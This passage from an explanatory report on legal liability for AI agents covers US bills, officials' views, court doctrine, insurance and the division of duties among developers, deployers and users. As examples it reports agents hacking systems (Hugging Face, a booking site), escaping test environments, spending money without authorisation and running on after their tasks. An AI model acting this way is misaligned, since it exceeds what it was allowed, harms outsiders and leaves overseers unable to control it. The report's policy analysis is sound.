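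The rival may not be able to sue. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but it lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals as those who may bring a claim. If the rival is a company, it might have to rely on an attorney general to act.

#### Hacking by agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that it had, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it.

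A US senator's bill would set different liability standards for operators and developers of AI agents, according to a Chinese-language summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

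The careful shop owner would not be liable on either description, having neither known about the break-in nor taken a reckless risk. The developer would be in a weaker position, because leading developers test whether their models can hack and could hardly deny knowing the results. A case would mostly depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. That is a sensible question in a claim for damages, but it is more troubling in a criminal case, because "should have known" is close to ordinary negligence, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison.

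#### Liability without carelessness

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would do the most to extend responsibility beyond the user. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

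In the example of the 10,000 careful shops, the developer would have to compensate the victims of all ten break-ins a year. It would therefore gain by preventing the ones it could, even if it passed some of the cost on to its customers.

A final bill would also have to deal with users who cause harm on purpose. If the shop owner had ordered the break-in, making the developer pay might help the rival get compensated quickly. But the developer should be able to recover the money from the owner, or the law would remove the best reason for holding users responsible.

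#### Loyalty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* would protect users from their own agents. It calls for agents to act with a duty of loyalty to the user and in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a lawyer must put a client's interests first. The bill would also restrict how companies profit from users' data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep a register of trusted agents. A shopping agent that secretly favoured retailers paying its developer would breach this duty of loyalty.

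An agent's loyalty to its user doesn't protect other people, though. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Because the agent was serving its user, the person who lost the place would need protection from a different law.

#### A bill that points back at the user

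Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would instead shield developers from some claims when professionals use their tools. Her office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", according to NBC News. The bill wouldn't protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct, and it doesn't cover self-driving vehicles.

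The argument works for a lawyer checking citations, but badly for a radiologist who has no way to check a risk score. The shield would be easier to defend if it depended on whether the professional could realistically check the output rather than on whether they held a licence.

Opponents of new liability rules also worry about competition. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. The concern is that too much liability would slow developers down. That doesn't justify shifting the cost to users, who would also use AI less if they had to pay for its mistakes.

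### Does liability follow the maker or the instruction?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but its officials have differed on who should be sued. *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reported his message to the companies that government "cannot absolve you of responsibility".

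FTC chair Andrew Ferguson put more weight on the person giving the orders. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have wills of their own. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Hennis describes this view as liability that "follows the instruction".

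Ferguson and Bessent would both hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, since the company built the agents and set their task. They could disagree if a customer ordered an agent to break into a rival's system. The customer would be responsible under Ferguson's principle, but under Bessent's, taken literally, the developer would be responsible too.

The careful shop is a harder case for Ferguson. He argues that when a tool does what it's told, nobody asks what to do about the tool. But the shop asked for public prices and the agent did something else, which a tool like a hammer can't do. Ferguson also said audit trails showed that the agents which had supposedly broken loose were following instructions. That is at best half true of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI told its agents to attack a different target and ruled out other methods.

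Ferguson's record suggests that he distinguishes a tool's maker from its users. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed an FTC order in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later cancelled the order. But he isn't simply shielding developers, as the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

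Ferguson's remarks aren't binding, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks their emphasis on audit trails will in practice require companies to log who authorised a task, what access they granted and which limits they enforced. Such a log could also protect a careful user if the agent can't alter it.

### What can courts do without a new law?

Current American law is unlikely to go as far as Bessent's principle. Ryan Calo, the law professor who discussed the hacking cases, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. American courts have traditionally reserved it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and they often weigh an activity's value to the community. Without strict liability, AI makers would be liable only for what they build or release carelessly.

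Victims suing for negligence would have to show what a careful developer would have done, but standards for testing and monitoring AI are still emerging. Calo nevertheless expects these claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

Product liability law can also look beyond the user to the developer. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a court let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer go forward, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable. Treating AI as a product may also help victims less than it appears, because in many states the test for a faulty design is whether it could reasonably have been safer, which is close to asking whether the developer took enough care.

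Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the September hearing that state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could already support some civil cases. He also wants Congress to fill the gaps. LaCasse reports that he suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer under the main hacking law. He also suggested holding both strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. The rival could then sue over its stolen customer list, though the careful shop might be a defendant too. Under strict liability, a patient badly hurt because an agent shut down a hospital's computers wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

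## How could duties be divided among developers, deployers and users?

Making the developer and the deployer strictly liable would help that patient get compensation, but it wouldn't settle what each should have done to prevent the shutdown. Proposals for dividing such duties usually rely on one or more of five principles, which assign a duty to whoever controls the risk, knows about it, can prevent it most cheaply, profits from it or can insure against it.

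These principles often place duties on different parties. Suppose an online travel company offers an AI agent that sometimes books the wrong dates. The customer controls what to ask for, the developer knows most about how often the agent gets dates wrong, and the travel company earns a commission on every booking. Either company could buy insurance far more easily than the customer.

Control and knowledge are also conditions for blame, so they are the best guide when breaching the duty will lead to punishment. Profit and insurance are reasons to make someone pay, not to punish them. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a record of discussions among lawyers convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests asking whether each party's share of the risk matches its share of the benefits. That seems fair, but users benefit too, and a company that profits from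 a risk may have no way to reduce it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law usually give most weight to cheap prevention. Suppose 10,000 people use the booking agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $400 to a wrong date. About 100 people would lose a total of $40,000. If every customer checked the booking, it would take time worth $3 each, or $30,000 in total, and prevent half of the losses. The developer could instead spend $15,000 on a fix that prevents 80 percent of them.

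| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Customers check | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer makes the fix | $15,000 | $8,000 | $23,000 |
| Both | $45,000 | $4,000 | $49,000 |

The last row assumes that checks would catch half of the errors left after the fix.

Checking costs a customer $3 and saves $2 on average, so a sensible customer wouldn't check even if she had to bear the whole loss. Under the user-responsibility rule, customers would pay for the errors and nobody would prevent them. The developer's fix costs $1.50 per customer and saves $3.20, so the duty should go to the developer.

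Customers might get the fix without any legal duty if they knew the error rates and could switch to a better agent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes this point about people who choose to rely on AI, but adds that developers can't fully predict what a complex system will do and so can't fully inform anyone.

The answer changes if a check costs only 10 cents, perhaps because the agent shows the dates in large type before it pays. The total would then be $21,000 with checks alone, $23,000 with the fix alone and $20,000 with both, so both parties should act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. It also says that the person who approves an agent's last step is currently exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused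 the error is not.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Negligence law protects careful users, and victims bear the remaining losses, so they have a reason to be careful too. But Herbosch points out that negligence law may do little to limit how much a company uses a risky system, so long as it takes care each time. One comment on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* adds that a developer may prefer not to test its model, because any danger it finds becomes evidence against it.

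IMDA's group applied negligence law to an invented case. Alice asks her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and tells it to get her permission before doing anything sensitive. The agent can't open the file with her details, so it hacks the company that stores it. In its reasoning, the agent writes that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. Other people's data leak, and some of them lose money to identity theft.

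The group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly. But the company that built the agent might not owe a duty of care to strangers whose data it had never handled. The group also accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would get nothing.

Strict liability does not require proof of fault, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers it a viable option where nobody can identify fault. In product law, its purest form applies to manufacturing defects. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, the maker pays for any resulting injury, however careful it was. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

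Herbosch combines the two approaches. People who never chose to deal with an AI could claim against both its developer and its deployer. The developer of a complex system would be strictly liable, while the deployer would have a duty of care that grows with what it knows. If a developer warned a hospital that its system misreads children's scans, and the hospital used it on children anyway, the hospital couldn't pass the loss back to the developer. Developers would therefore have a reason to tell deployers more.

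The no-fault proposal would instead make whoever runs the model strictly liable. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when running it on Google's computers, Google would be liable for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware, and a private individual would be liable for a DeepSeek model they ran on a home computer. For most commercial chatbots, a company would be liable rather than the customer. But a company could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with no money to pay damages.

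Some of IMDA's members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless developers identically, though a careful developer should cause fewer accidents and so pay less. Their worry about open-ended liability is more serious, since one agent's mistake can harm thousands of people. The group considered capping the amount or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses.

Burgess (2026) defends almost the opposite view in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that because everyone in a chain of services can refuse what the previous party offers, responsibility passes down the chain to the agent's owner and finally to the person who chose to use the service. Freedom to refuse is a good reason to hold people responsible for choosing an agent, but it gives them little control over what the agent does next. The argument also doesn't apply to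 a business whose system the agent breaks into, because that business hasn't accepted anything from anyone in the chain.

### Does the AI have an owner?

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose sorting AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation is accountable for them. They took the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

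| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | **Pomeranian:** a city's information chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims. | **Fox:** an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates it, but a creator who shares a malicious model could be liable. |
| Higher risk | **Pit bull:** a system that prioritises emergency patients. It needs closer regulation, and the hospital or manufacturer can be liable. | **Wolf:** agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight. Existing law may not reach anyone. |

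An agent can move between these classes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. He compares an agent that keeps running after its task ends to a stray dog, and suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a "dog collar" identifying its owner. This is one of the scheme's most practical ideas, because users can easily register an agent and victims would then know whom to contact.

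The scheme is less helpful for dividing responsibility among several parties. A dog usually has one owner, but an AI system's developer, deployer and user may each control part of what it does. *Governing agentic AI* (2026) partly addresses this by distinguishing three cases: one firm builds and deploys the agent, two known firms share those roles, or nobody can identify the developer or deployer. The Hugging Face break-in fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, which Farrar considers it a version of, because OpenAI was clearly accountable.

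For AIs that really are like wolves, Weinstock thinks the law may eventually have to let people sue the AI directly. *Governing agentic AI* argues that legal personhood wouldn't be enough, because corporations, and even rivers with legal rights, act through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. Arbel (2026) suggests an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs, with its own assets. Victims could then claim against those assets, but only if people set up such companies for their agents. The owners of the most dangerous agents may be the least willing to do so.

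### Would compulsory insurance help?

One reply to the no-fault proposal suggests requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as car owners generally must. This would make it harder for a company to avoid paying victims by using a subsidiary with no money. Compulsory insurance works best alongside strict liability, because under negligence law it still wouldn't pay the victims of a company that had been careful.

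Another option is a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the net. The stick is an ordinary lawsuit, and the carrot is immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. The fund would pay quickly, but if every company contributed the same amount, none would gain much by preventing harm. Immunity might make companies more open, but victims would lose their claims, so immunity would be hard to justify without a fund.

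Insurers would struggle at first to match premiums to risk. They have records of millions of car accidents, but AI models change so often that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's version. They could start by setting easily verified conditions, such as a spending limit or a ban on storing passwords. Herbosch adds that society could bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies when many of an AI's benefits go to other people, as the benefits of drug research might.

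### When one party can't pay

Suppose an AI purchasing agent breaks into a seller's system and does $100,000 of damage. A court finds the user 20 percent responsible for ignoring a warning, the deployer 50 percent responsible for switching off a safeguard, and the developer 30 percent responsible for leaving a known fault unrepaired. The deployer is insolvent. If each party pays only its own share, the seller recovers $20,000 from the user and $30,000 from the developer, or $50,000 in all.

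Under joint and several liability, the seller can claim the whole $100,000 from any party at fault, so the user and the developer have to cover the missing $50,000. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, the user pays $40,000 in total and the developer $60,000. This protects the seller but can be harsh on the user, who could owe all $100,000 for a fifth of the fault if the developer were out of reach too.

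Under one compromise in the United States, only a party with at least 51 percent of the fault has to cover what the others fail to pay. No party in this case reaches that share, so the seller would be back to $50,000. A legislature could instead make developers and larger deployers cover unpaid shares, while private individuals pay only their own.

Joint liability may also correct for a bias in how people assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in short stories about AI accidents, such as a faked kidnapping. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself. After the researchers explained that an AI can't bear legal fault, these participants moved that blame to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

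Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because courts deduct the victim's own share first. In the $100,000 case, if a jury shifted 10 percentage points of fault to the seller, the seller would recover $10,000 less, or nothing in states that deny compensation to victims who are at all at fault. These mock jurors judged alone, so real juries may behave differently.

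### Duties at each level of autonomy

Liability rules apply after something goes wrong, but institutions also need to tell people what to do beforehand. IMDA's group began with what each party controls, which changes as a system does more by itself. The table below combines that approach with Feng and colleagues' five user roles, grouped into three levels.

| How the system works | The user | The deployer | The developer |
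|---|---|---|---|
| The user sees each result before using it (operator or collaborator) | Sets the task honestly, heeds warnings and checks what a person in that position can check | Chooses a suitable system, trains users and gives them time to check | Tests the system, discloses its error rates and repairs known faults |
| The system works alone between questions or approvals (consultant or approver) | Sets clear limits, reads the plan, considers important requests and stops the system when told | Decides which actions need approval, keeps requests few enough to read and keeps logs | Makes the system ask before irreversible actions and respect a refusal |
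| The user sees the results afterwards (observer) | Sets the task honestly, heeds warnings and stops the system when told | Restricts access, monitors the system, samples its work and keeps logs | Blocks serious harm by design, tests under realistic conditions, and repairs or withdraws a faulty system |

Duties in the upper rows also apply in the lower rows wherever a party can still carry them out. A small business that is both deployer and user can restrict the agent's access, but it may need the developer to supply training and readable logs. When consumers use a developer's own app, the developer has the deployer's duties too.

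A party that breaches its duty should be liable for the resulting harm. If nobody breached a duty and an agent working alone injured an outsider, the developer could pay, backed by insurance. This is the most debatable part of the scheme, because it makes a developer pay even if it was careful. But the developer can reduce such accidents for all its customers at once and spread the remaining cost among them.

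In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a similar standard for developers. A "Reasonable Agent" would check its limits, make clear what it doesn't know, confirm its plan with the user and keep a log that investigators can use. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but not to spend that much. An agent that met the standard would have waited for him to wake up.

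### Four test cases

The case of a student who submits an essay with an invented source belongs in the top row. Looking up a source takes a few minutes, so the student keeps the duty to check and can fairly lose marks for not doing so. The university should give clear instructions and, if it supplied the chatbot, warn students that the chatbot invents sources. The developer should work to reduce such errors, but its failure to prevent them doesn't excuse a student who could easily have checked.

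Responsibility for a lawyer's filing divides in much the same way, though more is at stake. The lawyer is responsible to the court, and the firm is responsible for any deadline that left no time to check the filing. Yao would apply existing law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation when people act on an AI's advice. A vendor that advertised citations as verified when the cases were invented might therefore also owe the client compensation, without reducing the lawyer's duty to the court.

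An opaque risk score also belongs in the top row, because a radiologist reads it before acting. But the level of autonomy is misleading in this case, since the radiologist can't check a score such as a 72 percent risk of cancer. The radiologist is therefore responsible only for how they use the system, and the hospital and the developer have to test the score.

*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if a tool can't explain its output, doctors should at least be able to justify relying on it. Doctors could cite good results and the patient's own values. The paper accepts that explanations may still matter for audits and legal accountability.

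If the cancer risk score proves unreliable for older patients, the developer and the hospital should be responsible for the harm. But patients can be harmed even when the score is accurate. Among 100 patients correctly given a 72 percent risk, about 28 don't have cancer, and a biopsy might injure one of them. Because the score wouldn't be defective, even strict product liability might not cover the injury, and that patient would need compensation from a no-fault fund.

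As an example of the last case, suppose a café owner tells an agent to buy coffee for less than $500, and it breaks into a seller's system to get a discount. The owner set an honest task, had no warning and saw the result only afterwards, so she has met her duties in the bottom row. She should pay the proper price for any coffee she keeps, but not for the damage. The company that supplied the agent would have to show that it restricted the agent's access and kept logs. The developer would have to show that it tested for break-ins and tried to block them. Even if both did, the developer would still pay the seller. If the owner had watched the agent guess passwords and let it continue, she would owe a share of the damages.

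Haykel describes a much smaller failure by a real purchasing agent. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. He had logged Operator in to his grocery account, but OpenAI's safeguard should have made it ask before buying anything. Only OpenAI could repair that safeguard, though the journalist could have withheld the login.

### Objections to sharing the duties

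Users might become careless if someone else pays for the damage. The table still gives them duties, and a user who ignores a warning would owe a share of the damage. Insurance could also require users to pay the first few hundred dollars of each claim, as car insurance often does.

Developers might respond to greater liability by releasing fewer products. In the booking example, a developer that had to pay for every wrong date would spend $15,000 on the fix and $8,000 on compensation, or $2.30 per customer. Without the fix, customers lose an average of $4 each, so they would gain even if the developer charged them the full $2.30. The concern about fewer products is stronger for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their cost well and small developers may not find insurance. A cap on liability would help those developers, but victims or taxpayers would have to cover losses above the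 cap.

A victim may be unable to reach the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The original developer could test the model before release but can't repair or switch off copies that other people run. Whoever runs a copy should therefore take over the duties to limit and monitor it. A business that can't do this could pay a hosting company to do it, or choose a model whose developer provides support. If nobody can trace the person running the copy, only a fund can compensate the victim.

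*A Legal Framework for AI Agents* rejects any scheme designed in advance, because nobody can foresee every complication, and favors letting courts update agency law case by case. Most of IMDA's group also thought existing law could handle many cases. But a hospital buying a system now can't wait for a court to decide who should test it. It can write the duties into its contract and revise them later. Kolt (2026) adds that incentives and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, which is another reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. Limits on an agent's access can prevent harm even if nobody understands its decisions.

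Sharing responsibility can also leave each party with too little reason to act. If the developer of the booking agent bears only 30 percent of the losses, a $15,000 fix saves it just $9,600, so it does better by leaving the fault alone. IMDA's group considered having one party compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others. That would speed up payment, but a developer that recovered 70 percent would still bear only 30 percent of the losses and have little reason to make the fix. Liability for breaching a specific duty works better, because a developer that failed to make a required fix would owe the full $32,000 in losses that the fix would have prevented, which is more than the $15,000 the fix costs.
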